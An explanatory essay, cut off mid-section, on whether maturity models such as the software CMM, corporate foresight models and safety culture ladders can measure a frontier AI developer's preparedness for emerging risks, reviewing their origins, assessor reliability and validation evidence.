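# Can maturity models measure how prepared an AI developer is for emerging risks?

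## What a maturity model is and what it would have to show

A maturity model is a scheme for rating an organisation's practices. Its designers define an ordered series of levels, usually from improvised practice at the bottom to practice that is measured and steadily improved at the top. In an appraisal, assessors gather evidence about the organisation and decide which level its practices have reached. *Maturity Models in Information Systems Research* (Poeppelbuss, Niehaves and colleagues, 2011) reviewed seventy-six articles on such models and found that much of the research was based on the Capability Maturity Model for software (CMM). Designers have since applied the form to many other fields, including safety culture and corporate foresight.

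A similar instrument might help outsiders judge whether the companies that train the most capable AI models are ready for risks that nobody has faced before. That depends on what a maturity score can predict. The CMM is the natural place to start because its makers were unusually open about their assumptions.

### A buyer's problem

The model began as an answer to a purchasing problem. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense was buying more and more software and getting it late. *Introduction to Software Process Improvement* (Humphrey, 1992) cited an unpublished review of 17 major defence software contracts in which the average schedule was 28 months, the average overrun was 20 months, and no project finished on time. Watts Humphrey, who had led software quality work at IBM, moved in 1986 to the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. That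 year the Air Force asked the institute for a consistent way to identify the most capable contractors before awarding contracts.

In a later oral history, InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 19*, Humphrey recalled asking how the officials had chosen the 17. They told him that these were all of their large systems. He replied that they did not have a selection problem, because everyone was failing and there was no good contractor to pick. He proposed looking instead for the characteristics of people who do good software work, and with colleagues he drew up a list of about a hundred questions. He wanted to include only practices with some evidence linking them to good performance, but hardly anyone had such evidence. By his account, the only real evidence came from his own time on OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system. Other people with experience of software and procurement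 reviewed the questions, but nobody had derived the list by comparing contractors who delivered with contractors who did not.

The ladder of stages came from manufacturing. In *Quality Is Free* (1979), the management writer Philip Crosby published a grid with five stages of attitude to quality, named Uncertainty, Awakening, Enlightenment, Wisdom and Certainty. C2 Wiki's *Quality Management Maturity Grid* lists the six aspects on which a company was meant to rate itself, from management's understanding of quality to how the company handled problems. One of the six, the cost of quality as a percentage of sales, is a result that an accountant could check. Humphrey's group at IBM adapted the grid to software, and he took it with him to the institute. The software model that grew out of it has no row for a result like the cost of quality, and almost all of its goals concern practices.

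*A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) turned the answers to the questions into a score. Each question was answered yes or no, and some were marked with an asterisk as especially important. A project reached level 2 with yes answers to at least 80% of the level 2 questions and 90% of the asterisked ones. For level 3, the assessors pooled the questions for levels 2 and 3 and applied the same pass marks, and they continued this way for higher levels. The organisation's level was the average over the projects they had assessed. According to a footnote, the percentages were "arbitrarily established to promote consistency and objectivity". The averaging is also questionable, because the levels are only ranked. The method doesn't define how far level 2 is from level 3, so a mean of several levels has no clear meaning.

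### Levels, process areas and appraisals

Many users mistook the questionnaire for the whole model, which its makers regretted. They published a fuller version in 1991, and *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes the revision that became the standard reference. The model has five levels, and each level above the first contains several "key process areas", or clusters of related activities that an organisation has to master.

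| Level | What the work is like | Key process areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Initial | Improvised, sometimes chaotic; success depends on individuals | None |
| 2 Repeatable | Basic project management lets teams repeat earlier successes on similar work | Requirements management; project planning; project tracking and oversight; subcontract management; quality assurance; configuration management |
| 3 Defined | The organisation has a documented standard process, which each project adapts | Organisation process focus; organisation process definition; training programme; integrated software management; software product engineering; intergroup coordination; peer reviews |
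| 4 Managed | Managers measure both process and product and keep them within numerical limits | Quantitative process management; software quality management |
| 5 Optimizing | Measurements and trials of new methods feed continuous improvement | Defect prevention; technology change management; process change management |

The 18 areas have 52 goals in total, and each goal has more specific practices under it. One goal of project planning, for example, is that the team documents its estimates for use in planning and tracking. One practice under that goal is to estimate the size of the software by following a written procedure. The practices are a guide, and a firm may meet the goal in another way. But an organisation satisfies an area only if it meets every goal in it, and it reaches a level only if it satisfies every area at that level and at the levels below. A contractor with excellent peer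 reviews but no control over changing requirements is therefore at level 1.

Paulk and colleagues expected organizations to take several years to move from level 1 to level 2, and around two years for each level after that. When Humphrey tallied the assessments of 59 American software sites up to January 1992, most were at level 1 and none had reached level 4 or 5. The model's makers acknowledged that they had described those two levels by analogy with other industries and from a handful of examples.

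An appraisal has six steps. The organisers choose and train a team of experienced software professionals. People at the site fill in the maturity questionnaire. The team studies the answers to decide what to investigate, then visits the site to interview staff and read documents. It draws up findings on strengths and weaknesses, and finally a profile that shows which process areas the organisation has satisfied. The team uses the questionnaire only to guide its investigation, and relies on professional judgement to decide whether each area is satisfied.

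The same six steps served two purposes. In what the institute called an assessment, a company examined itself. Six to eight of its own professionals, with one or two trained coaches, spent five days on site, typically interviewed 50 or more people, and kept the results confidential. In a "capability evaluation", an outside team visited a company bidding for a contract and gave its findings to the buyer. Paulk and colleagues warned that results could differ between the two methods, and even between successive uses of the same method, because the team has to decide what counts as "the organisation" and which projects to sample.

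The second purpose gives a company an obvious reason to make its answers look good. Humphrey thought this danger was small. He argued that a well-run project leaves records, such as change requests, approvals and minutes, that people who have not done the work cannot fake. This is a reasonable point about crude bluffing, although he supported it with experience rather than figures. It is less reassuring about paper compliance, where a company holds meetings and keeps minutes but the meetings change nothing.

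One successor to the CMM, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), merged it with related models. The Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2001) covers both systems engineering and software engineering. Another successor, the international standard ISO/IEC 15504, scores the capability of each process separately, such as software design or testing, whereas the CMM gave the whole organisation one level.

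### The premise

A maturity level describes an organisation's practices, and it indicates results only if organisations that score higher also tend to perform better. *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999) calls this assumption a premise of all assessment models. In the 1987 method, the assumption is a causal claim that the quality of a software product stems largely from the quality of the process used to produce it.

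Paulk and colleagues made the premise testable. They predicted that as maturity rises, projects will land closer to their targets on average, results will vary less around those targets, and the targets themselves will improve, with lower costs and shorter schedules. Humphrey cautioned that capability is not the same as performance. A team with a good process can still run into unexpected problems, and a chaotic team can still succeed, so a single success or failure at a level 5 firm does not confirm or refute the model. The only fair test is to compare many organisations, which researchers eventually did for software.

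Most maturity models have not been empirically validated. *Maturity Models Development in IS Research* (Lasrado, Vatrapu and Andersen, 2015) found that empirical validation was scarce in information systems research, and it cites an earlier review in which only 7 of 105 models had been developed or validated with any empirical method.

Three terms from measurement theory help describe what a good test of a maturity model would find. Reliability is the degree to which different assessors, or the same assessor twice, give the same score. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight when someone steps off and straight back on. Convergent validity is agreement between different instruments meant to measure the same thing, as when an ear thermometer and an oral thermometer both show a fever. Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast later outcomes that matter. A driving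 test has predictive validity if people who score well go on to have fewer crashes than people who barely pass.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A scale that always reads three kilos heavy is reliable but wrong. Agreement between maturity models can also mislead. Lasrado and colleagues found that designers repeatedly reused the structure of the CMM and Crosby's grid, and two models copied from the same source may agree because they share its mistakes. Reliability is still a minimum requirement, because a score cannot predict much if one team would put a firm at level 1 and another would put it at level 3. Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, in *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods*, suggest that predictive validity is the most important kind, which seems right for anyone who wants to act on a score.

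### Three uses, three burdens of proof

How much validity a score needs depends on its intended use. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes the American professional standards for testing, which define validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses". The standards' chapter on *Validity* gives the example of a conscientiousness test that might be used in counselling or in an employment decision. Evidence that justifies using the test in counselling does not automatically justify using it to turn down a job applicant.

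The least demanding use of a maturity model is to guide an organisation's own improvement. The score hardly matters for this purpose. The appraisal is worthwhile if the team finds real weaknesses and fixing them improves the organisation. If the advice is poor, staff who know the work can ignore it.

Comparing organisations requires more. A buyer or investor who ranks two firms needs assessors who would agree with each other, appraisals of similar scope, and some reason to think that the higher-ranked firm will do better on average. Being right on average is enough for a buyer with many contracts, who can tolerate being wrong about some of them. In the mid-1990s, Goldenson and colleagues noted that the US Navy and Air Force were already using assessment scores in awarding contracts, and that firms were under pressure to reach level 3 even though the assumptions behind this lacked adequate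 evidence.

Poeppelbuss and colleagues list three purposes of maturity models: describing an organisation, comparing it with others, and prescribing its next steps. Deciding who may do something dangerous is not among them. Suppose that well-rated firms have half as many accidents as badly rated ones. The score would be very useful to a buyer, but much less useful to a regulator licensing a single firm to handle something that must never escape, because half of a serious risk may still be far too much. The regulator needs evidence about that particular harm and about firms close to the pass mark, and that evidence must still hold after firms have learned that their permission depends on the score.

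### Risks without a record

All three uses could apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. Sixteen companies promised one around the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and four more did so later. By December 2025 twelve had published theirs, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

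Most of the frameworks set thresholds. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving people with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon. It tests its models for that ability and commits to stronger security and safeguards once a model comes close to having it. The threats METR found most often in the frameworks were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework.

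A framework of this kind is already partly risk anticipation, which means finding emerging risks, judging them and preparing for them before they cause harm. An emerging risk is one that is new, or newly serious, with little or no record of past harm. Some frameworks explicitly cover unknown risks. OpenAI's highest threshold, for example, covers abilities that bring a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". An assessor can check whether OpenAI has put someone in charge of watching for such a threat, whether that person has staff and a budget, and whether management listens to them. People mainly want to know whether that person would notice the threat in time, and interviews and documents give only indirect evidence of that.

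Predicting a software contractor's performance was an easier problem than measuring preparedness for emerging risks, because a contractor's next project ends within a few years and everyone can then see whether it was late. There is no such date for a catastrophe that has not happened. If nothing goes wrong at a developer, the reason may be good preparation, luck, or that the danger was never real, and statistics will not separate these explanations with only about a dozen companies to compare. The CMM also relied on repetition throughout. The 1987 method assumed that past experience predicts future performance, level 2 is about repeating success on similar projects, and level 4 needs a process stable enough to measure. Humphrey wrote that a level 2 organisation faces major risks when it meets new challenges.

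In discussing systems without precedent, Paulk and colleagues accepted that new technology makes results less predictable, but they argued that mature organisations would still catch problems earlier than immature ones. If that holds for AI developers, an appraisal of a developer's general discipline would give outsiders some evidence of its preparedness, even for dangers that no one has listed. But Paulk and colleagues offer no data on this, and the problems they had in mind were largely software defects. A team looking for defects can check the software against a specification, but no one has a specification for an unprecedented threat.

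## How safety and foresight models were built, and whether assessors agree

In business, foresight means the organised effort to notice changes outside a company early and prepare for them. It is about the closest thing to risk anticipation that anyone has put on a maturity scale. *Foresight Maturity Model (FMM)* (Terry Grim, 2009) presented what Grim called the first model of its kind. She explained that the field had lacked one because practitioners say the results of their work lie too far in the future and are affected by too many other things. Good foresight also often prevents something, so there is no visible result to assess afterwards. An AI developer watching for unprecedented dangers could raise the same objections. Grim's model therefore rates practices rather than results.

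### A foresight model on the software pattern

Grim had been a software engineer and manager at IBM, which used the CMM when writing software for the space shuttle. Her model keeps the CMM's general structure and divides foresight into six disciplines and 25 practices. For each practice, it briefly describes what an assessor would see at each of five levels. She calls these descriptions snapshots and does not mean them to be complete.

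| Discipline | Number of practices | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 5 | Set up processes that turn foresight into action |
| Framing | 3 | Find the real problem behind the one people have stated |
| Scanning | 5 | Spot outliers, meaning signals from outside the system that could change it |
| Forecasting | 4 | Consider as wide a range of plausible futures as possible |
| Visioning | 4 | Bring the organisation's hidden assumptions into the open |
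| Planning | 4 | Work out what follows from different futures and actions |

At level 1, "ad hoc", people work without plans or expertise. At level 2, "aware", the organisation knows that better practice exists and is learning from outsiders and from its own past. At level 3, "capable", it follows one consistent approach everywhere, with acceptable performance and return on investment. At level 4, "mature", it has invested in deeper expertise and more advanced processes. At level 5, "world-class", it has a reputation as a leader and often invents methods that others adopt.

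The definition of level 3 is awkward because it includes a result, acceptable performance, and nobody can see the results of foresight in time. Level 5 depends on how a firm compares with its peers, so the least bad firm could be rated world-class even if the entire industry is bad at spotting some kind of danger.

The model's content came from professional futurists. Grim took five of the disciplines from *Thinking about the Future*, a book in which 36 futurists described their best practices, and expanded the book's sixth area, acting, into leadership. For the individual practices, she drew on research, her teaching as an adjunct professor of futures studies, and consultation with futurists at Social Technologies, a foresight consulting firm that supported her work. These sources are decent evidence of what experienced futurists consider good work. But the model has the same gap as Humphrey's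 first questionnaire, because Grim did not compare organisations that saw a change coming with those that missed it.

She did give a clear rule for adding up the ratings. A discipline gets the level of its weakest practice, and she says explicitly that it does not get the average. Scanning, for example, has five practices. Suppose an assessor rates a company as follows:

| Scanning practice | Level |
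|---|---|
| Map the areas to explore | 2 |
| Keep collecting information from varied, credible sources | 3 |
| Spot outliers | 4 |
| Combine internal and external information | 3 |
| Keep a useful store of what people have found | 3 |

Grim's rule puts the company at level 2 for scanning. The five ratings average 3, and Grim thinks level 3 is usually the best value for money. Using the average instead of Grim's rule would therefore move the company from "needs work" to "good enough" without any change in what its staff do.

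The rule also affects what a manager will do next to raise the score. Under Grim's rule, only improving the map can raise it. If the scores are averaged, one step up on any practice raises the result by the same amount, so the manager will pick the easiest step.

Scoring by the weakest practice makes sense if the practices depend on each other. This is plausible for the store of information, because a signal that nobody can find again is of little use. It is less plausible for the map. Outliers are by definition missing from the map, so a company with a poor map that is excellent at spotting outliers might catch a surprise that a company with a better map misses. Grim's rule would rate the second company higher. She presents the rule as a principle and offers no data to support it.

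### Nineteen companies and 107 interviews

René Rohrbeck did far more fieldwork for his model in *Corporate Foresight* (2011). He drew up a list of criteria from earlier research, then revised it through case studies of 19 companies, 18 of them European, in industries including telecommunications, cars, electronics and energy. The research laboratories of Deutsche Telekom, one of the 19, funded the work.

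Earlier case studies relied on the people who do foresight to judge whether it was useful, and those people have an obvious reason to say yes. Rohrbeck therefore also interviewed the managers who were supposed to use the results, whom he called internal customers. Of his 107 interviews, 42 were with internal customers, 37 with people in charge of foresight activities and 28 with the staff who carried them out. This improved on the earlier studies, but the coverage was uneven, since Deutsche Telekom supplied 19 of the 42 internal customers and three companies supplied none.

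The model went through several rounds. Rohrbeck had a draft after 41 interviews and presented it to practitioners from 14 companies at a conference in December 2007. He then revisited the first companies, studied ten more, and took the revised version to a second conference, with 27 companies, in October 2008. The interview transcripts ran to more than 1,600 pages, which he coded by topic. To become a criterion in the model, a topic had to meet three conditions:

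- An observer could find it in any kind of company.
- An informant or an earlier publication had linked it to the impact of foresight.
- An assessor could judge it objectively.

Twenty-one criteria of capability remained, in five groups: the information a company uses, its methods, its people and networks, its organisation, and its culture. The most relevant criterion for emerging risks is "reach", or how far beyond its present business a company looks. A company with little reach watches only its current markets, while one with more reach also watches neighbouring markets and what Rohrbeck calls white spaces, areas that seem irrelevant now but could produce a disruptive change. An assessor can check whether a company has assigned anyone to watch white spaces, but that person may still fail to recognise such a change.

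The second condition is the weak point because it lets a criterion in if a single informant believed that it mattered. Support for the criteria varied widely. Forty-three informants talked about linking foresight to other company processes, and only three mentioned the informal spread of insights, in one coded sentence each, but both became criteria. All five culture criteria had support from only three to nine informants each, and culture is also the hardest thing to assess from documents.

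Rohrbeck derived his maturity levels mainly from differences between the companies in his data, with some help from the literature. The top of the scale therefore largely describes the best that these companies were already doing. A company can learn a lot from the scale as a benchmark, but it has the same defect as Grim's "world-class" when used as a standard of preparedness, because the best current practice may not be good enough.

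At the end of the study, Rohrbeck visited six of the companies and showed them their scores. All six judged the analysis accurate, and three used it to start improvement projects. This shows that managers found the results recognisable and useful, but not that a second team would have reached the same scores. Rohrbeck concedes that some concerns about reliability remain. Two researchers conducted 80% of the interviews together, which protects against one person mishearing an answer, but his safeguards covered interviewing and coding and did not include independent scoring. A later study, which followed firms from 2008 to 2015, examined whether companies with higher scores did better.

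Rohrbeck also doubted that one ideal suits every company. His model includes six features of a company's situation, such as its size and the pace of change in its industry, which he assumed affect how much foresight it needs and what kind. A small firm in a slow-changing industry may be right to stay low on the scale. Published comparisons of companies' levels lose this qualification unless they also describe each company's situation.

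### From three types of organisation to a ladder

Safety specialists began to speak of "safety culture" after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Definitions vary, but most refer to the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously people in an organisation take safety. The best-known maturity models of safety culture grew out of a 1993 classification by Ron Westrum that was not about maturity.

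Westrum sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information. In a pathological organisation, people hoard it and use it for personal power. In a bureaucratic one, people share it according to rules, and it tends to stay within departments. In a generative one, people share it freely and treat failures as a chance to learn. The classification does not require a company to pass through one type to reach another.

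Patrick Hudson of Leiden University turned this typology into a sequence of levels in 2001. He renamed the bureaucratic type "calculative" and added a reactive level below it and a proactive level above it. Goncalves Filho and Waterson write in *Maturity Models and Safety Culture* that he made these changes to classify organisations more finely and to use words that industry employees would know. Those are sensible reasons for a teaching tool, but they are not evidence that organisations develop in this order.

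Hudson, whose experience was mainly with the oil company Shell, recalls in *Safety Management and Safety Culture* that before the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, auditors checked such things as whether a site had as many fire extinguishers as the law required. They checked only indirectly whether the site was safe. Formal safety management systems were an advance, but he thought them insufficient, because a company can define a system on paper and pass an audit without its staff believing in it. He wanted a culture in which people act safely without being told to and are willing to think the unthinkable. While Shell was developing its system, some people argued that with adequate management nobody would need plans for recovering from a failure. Hudson thought this dangerous at the time, and later took it as a sign of a calculative culture at best.

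Mark Fleming developed a rival ladder, which the UK's Health and Safety Executive published, also in 2001. RSSB's *Safety Culture ToolKit*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, traces its origins to a review of maturity models in other industries, including the CMM. *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, by Curti, Gallo and colleagues, describes both ladders roughly as follows:

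| Level | Hudson | Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pathological: little concern for safety and little investment in it | Emerging: safety is not a key business concern, and people see many accidents as unavoidable |
| 2 | Reactive: improvements come after accidents | Managing: the company works on prevention, but safety means following rules and procedures |
| 3 | Calculative: formal systems, audits and incident reporting are in place | Involving: workers cooperate with management, and the company monitors its safety performance |
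| 4 | Proactive: people look for problems before they cause harm | Cooperating: workers take responsibility for their own safety and that of others |
| 5 | Generative: safety is part of everyday operations, and everyone takes part | Continually improving: safety is a core value, and the company keeps looking for better controls |

Hudson's and Fleming's models each have five levels, but the levels do not match. A company with thorough procedures, regular audits and a workforce that takes no interest in them is at level 3, "calculative", on Hudson's model but at level 2 on Fleming's, because safety at the company still means following rules. An outsider who saw only the numbers would think one assessor had been generous, although both had applied their model correctly.

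Fleming's level descriptions also make predictive validity harder to test. RSSB's version describes organisations at the second-lowest level as having accident rates near the industry average, but accidents that tend to be more serious. If assessors use accident rates to assign levels, a correlation between the two is little evidence that the levels predict accidents.

Hudson's ladder later became part of Hearts and Minds, a Shell safety programme. Some organisations now assess their culture by sorting cards that describe the ladder's levels, though Steijn (2024) points out that the ladder's designers did not initially intend it as an assessment tool. The descriptions need to be precise only when somebody wants to compare crews. A crew can use imprecise descriptions to talk about its own habits, and slightly exaggerated ones may work better for that purpose.

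Nobody has shown convincingly that organisations move through these levels in order. Goncalves Filho and Waterson object that the models imply steady progress, when attitudes to safety can improve, fade or relapse over short periods. They found few attempts to explain what would move an organisation from one level to the next. They quote the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who wrote in 2006 that the field knew little or nothing about whether companies could move up the levels. He wanted studies that followed companies over years. Designers have kept building models without such a theory. Of the 41 publications in the review, 28 used levels derived from Westrum's types and six used levels derived from the CMM, often with new names. For example, the levels in a construction industry model run from "starting blocks" to "sprinting", and the lowest level in a food safety model is "amoral calculators".

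### How many models anyone has tested

Maturity models are much easier to write than to test. *A measurement framework to assess software maturity models* (Alshareef, 2025) reports a literature review by dos Santos-Neto and Costa of 409 articles published between 1973 and 2017. Only 12 of them, about 3%, dealt with validated models.

Lee, Gu and Jung (2019), in *Process maturity models*, counted models instead of articles. Starting from 2,381 journal articles published between 1993 and mid-2015, they identified 194 models. Five had been partially validated, and researchers had tested another 26 empirically using hypotheses. The five make up under 3% of the models, and the two groups together make up 16%.

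Even the 16% overstates the evidence relevant here. Some of the hypotheses concerned predictive validity, but others concerned unidimensionality, which is whether a set of questions all measure one thing. A model could pass that test even if its scores had no relation to how an organisation performs. Lee and colleagues also found validated models in only five sectors, so someone who adapts a model to a new field usually cannot rely on the original model's validation evidence.

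Safety culture models do no better. Goncalves Filho and Waterson sorted their 41 publications, which appeared between 2000 and early 2017, by main purpose. Thirty-three developed or adapted a model, four applied one, two tested validity and two tested reliability. They then looked for any evidence of testing at all, even as a side issue:

| Kind of evidence | What a researcher checks | Publications (of 41) |
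|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether the measurements are consistent | 11 |
| Content and face validity | Whether the model covers the right topics and looks right to employees | 14 |
| Convergent validity | Whether measures that ought to be related are related | 4 |
| Discriminant validity | Whether measures that ought to be unrelated are unrelated | 2 |
| None of these | | 18 |

The most common evidence of validity was that employees recognised their workplace in the model. This was also the weakest evidence, because employees may well recognise their workplace in a model that predicts nothing. The reviewers did not look for predictive validity.

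Little has changed since. *A Critical Review of Safety Culture Maturity Model Tools* (Mulyasari, Ciptomulyono and Sudiarno, 2023) covered 52 articles and concluded that many needed better tests of validity and reliability. In September 2025, Curti and colleagues updated the evidence with 17 studies published from 2021 onwards. Twelve of these presented new or adapted models. Five of the 12 tested reliability, and Curti and colleagues counted only two of the models as validated.

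The lack of tests does not show that the models fail. Goncalves Filho and Waterson note that companies use these models in many projects that are never published in journals. They also suggest that companies may use a maturity model mainly to get staff talking about safety, and that this conversation may be worth more than the score. But that would only justify using the models for self-improvement, not for ranking or licensing companies.

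### What agreement means, and how to measure it

The reliability studies in these reviews usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the answers to different questions rise and fall together. If employees who give high marks for communication also give high marks for training, alpha will be high. This is a sensible check on a questionnaire, but it does not show whether two assessors visiting the same site would assign the same level. Alpha can also be high when all the respondents work for the company and rate it too generously.

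For that, two assessors have to rate the same things separately. The obvious statistic is the percentage of ratings on which they agree, but this can flatter them. Suppose that two assessors each rate 100 sites, that each puts 80 sites at level 3 and 20 at level 2, and that they agree on 76. That sounds respectable. However, if they had handed out the same numbers of 3s and 2s at random, they would have agreed on about 68 sites anyway (64 where both said 3, and 4 where both said 2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

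kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two assessors achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement over chance. When levels are ordered, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 as less serious than one between levels 2 and 5.

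Convention partly determines what counts as a good kappa. When Curti and colleagues screened titles and abstracts for relevance, with two people judging each one separately, their kappa was 0.62, which counts as "substantial" by a common rule of thumb. They were reading identical short texts and applying written criteria that they had piloted. An appraisal team must decide whom to interview, which answers to believe and whether a half-finished reform counts, so it would be surprising if teams did much better without a lot of training.

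Trials of ISO/IEC 15504, a standard for assessing software processes, tested whether assessors agree. Each assessment team split into two groups that heard the same interviews and saw the same documents, then rated each process separately before comparing notes. Agreement was generally well above chance, though it varied. Sharing the evidence made agreement easier, because it removed the differences that arise when two teams collect their own. If an AI developer hired two auditing firms in succession, the firms would differ both in the evidence they collected and in how they judged it.

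The rule for combining ratings can also turn small disagreements into large ones. Suppose a company's five scanning practices are all at level 3, and an assessor rates each one correctly 90% of the time and one level too low otherwise, with mistakes independent of each other. The chance of getting all five right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so under Grim's weakest-practice rule the assessor will put the discipline at level 2 about 41% of the time. Two such assessors would agree on any single practice 82% of the time but on the discipline only 52% of the time. Averaging the ratings would reduce this problem, since one mistake would lower the result by only a fifth of a level. Real mistakes are not fully independent, and a team that discusses its ratings will catch some of them. But the CMM's all-or-nothing rule gives an assessor many more than five chances to make a mistake.

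Safety researchers also turn evidence into levels in different ways, which is another source of disagreement. Three of the studies that Curti and colleagues list used Hudson's ladder or a version of it, but each assigned levels differently. One, in the Iranian drilling industry, counted how often participants chose each level. Another, at an Indonesian logistics company, had researchers interpret interviews. A third, in Chinese construction, averaged questionnaire scores and assigned levels by numerical bands. A "calculative" rating could therefore mean that most staff chose that description, that a researcher thought it fitted, or that high and low scores averaged out to the middle.

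Different methods can produce very different assessments of the same workplace. Goncalves Filho and Waterson cite a study by Stian Antonsen, who compared a questionnaire-based account of the safety culture on a Norwegian oil and gas platform with a qualitative one. The two accounts differed dramatically, and he came to doubt that assessments of safety culture could predict anything. The study covered only one platform and did not test a maturity ladder, but most of the ladders rely on the same two methods, questionnaires and interviews, so they have the same problem.

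### Scoring oneself

All of this assumes that assessors are trying to be accurate, but organisations rating themselves may also want a high score. Grim accepted self-assessment for tracking an organisation's own progress, but specified an independent assessor when scores would be used to choose a supplier. Rohrbeck had the same worry about interviews, and treated what foresight staff said about the value of their own work with caution. Neither measured the size of this bias, which would require outsiders to rate the same organisations on the same criteria.

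The bias may well grow once other people see the scores. Goncalves Filho and Waterson warn that comparing organisations on safety culture can serve hidden agendas, and they say league tables invite gaming. Managers can also easily influence much of the evidence behind a maturity level. Curti and colleagues found that models mostly covered leadership, commitment, communication, participation and training, and made less use of statistics on accidents, injuries and occupational disease. Staff who know that a good result pleases their manager can report excellent communication without lying outright.

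An outside assessor removes some of this pressure but still depends on the company for access, documents and people to interview. Injury counts don't completely solve the problem either. Hudson shows that the rate of injuries that kept Shell's workers off work fell steeply from the mid-1980s, and he believes better safety management contributed. He also reports an analysis of one company in which a considerable part of the fall came from moving injured people onto restricted duties, so that their injuries no longer counted as lost time. He still thought attitudes to safety had really changed, and he may well be right. But a researcher who compares a company's own maturity score with its own injury count could find a correlation that partly reflects how keen the company is to look good on both.

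## Did higher scores go with better results? Statistical studies of firms and plants

To test whether a score predicts anything, a researcher needs the score and a later result for many organisations, preferably with the two coming from different people. Researchers have tried this for software since the mid-1990s. El Emam and Birk review the early studies, which mostly favoured the CMM. In one, Goldenson and Herbsleb surveyed people at organisations that had been appraised. People at organisations with higher maturity levels were more likely to call their organisation good or excellent on schedules, product quality, productivity, customer satisfaction and morale. The link with meeting budgets was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could fairly easily have produced it. In another study, researchers examined records of US Air Force contracts and found that more mature contractors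 generally came closer to their planned costs and schedules, as Paulk and colleagues had predicted. A study of fifteen projects at one organisation found only weak evidence, although every relationship was in the expected direction.

Published results probably make maturity models look more effective than they are. El Emam and Birk point out that companies rarely publicise failed improvement programmes, and that immature firms seldom keep the records that would show how badly they are doing. They add that people with a commercial interest in appraisals may suppress studies that find no benefit. Some of the most impressive figures also rest on unreliable data. One consultancy reported that clients who rose from the bottom to the top of its seven-level model raised productivity by 350% and cut defects by 90%, but when a client had no record of the effort it had spent, the consultants asked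 the project team to reconstruct it from memory.

### Software projects and their sponsors

El Emam and Birk's own study used data from the international trials of ISO/IEC 15504, the standard that scores each software process separately. Between 1996 and 1998 the trials collected 70 assessments from 44 organisations. For each project, El Emam and Birk added up the assessors' ratings for three processes (design, coding, and integration and testing), using only levels 1 to 3. They compared these scores with six ratings of the project's performance, from poor to excellent. The manager who had sponsored the assessment usually gave these performance ratings.

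They measured each link with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together in a perfectly straight line. To count, a correlation had to be at least 0.3 and statistically significant, under a stricter threshold than usual because they were running many tests. The correlations for organisations with more than 50 IT staff were as follows, with an asterisk on those that passed:

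| Performance of the project | Design (27 projects) | Coding (14 projects) | Integration and testing (18 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the budget | 0.48* | 0.88* | 0.20 |
| Meeting the schedule | 0.68* | 0.45 | −0.16 |
| Customer satisfaction | 0.47* | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Satisfying requirements | 0.52* | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Staff productivity | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.50* |
| Staff morale | 0.55* | 0.52 | −0.20 |

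Seven of the 18 correlations passed. In smaller organisations only one of 18 did, the one between design and meeting the schedule. *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999), a companion study of 56 projects, covered the work of establishing what the software must do. The only link it found was between higher scores for this process and higher productivity in the larger organisations.

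For design in larger organisations, this is fairly good evidence that higher scores go with better results. A correlation of 0.68 implies that the design score accounts for nearly half of the variation in how sponsors rated schedules. But the sponsors gave their ratings at about the time of the assessment, so the study did not test whether scores predict later results, even though the field calls this predictive validity. A sponsor who has just heard that the design process is excellent might also rate the project more favourably. The study also provides no evidence about levels 4 and 5, which El Emam and Birk left out because assessors often had not rated them. At least half of the projects had no capability at those levels.

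A level for a whole organisation combines many process scores, and this can make it a better predictor than its parts. In the companion study, El Emam and Birk derive a formula for the simplest case, where an assessor adds up k standardised scores:

correlation of the total = a / √((1 + (k − 1) × b) / k)

Here a is the average correlation between a single score and the result, and b is the average correlation between one score and another. If there are ten scores, a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the total has a correlation of 0.33 with the result. It explains 11% of the variation in results, compared with 4% for each score alone. This helps a buyer choosing a supplier, but a manager can't tell from the total which of the ten practices is worth improving. The formula applies to sums, whereas the CMM's all-or-nothing rule throws away much of the information that makes a sum a better predictor than a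 single score.

### Counting defects instead of asking

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 software products from one large IT firm. They measured quality by the number of defects found in the final rounds of testing, relative to the size of the product. Products made at higher CMM levels had fewer defects for their size. The better process took more effort, but it saved more by reducing rework, so on balance the products took less time and effort. Defect counts are stronger evidence than a sponsor's opinion, although these come from a single firm.

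A process that removes only minor defects, such as spelling mistakes, is of little use. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) analysed 7,545 defects in an inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code, which one firm built for one customer over twenty years. During that time the firm rose from level 1 to level 5. Outside teams appraised the firm, and the firm and its customer checked each other's records of each defect's severity. A defect counted as severe if it crashed the system or stopped a function from working.

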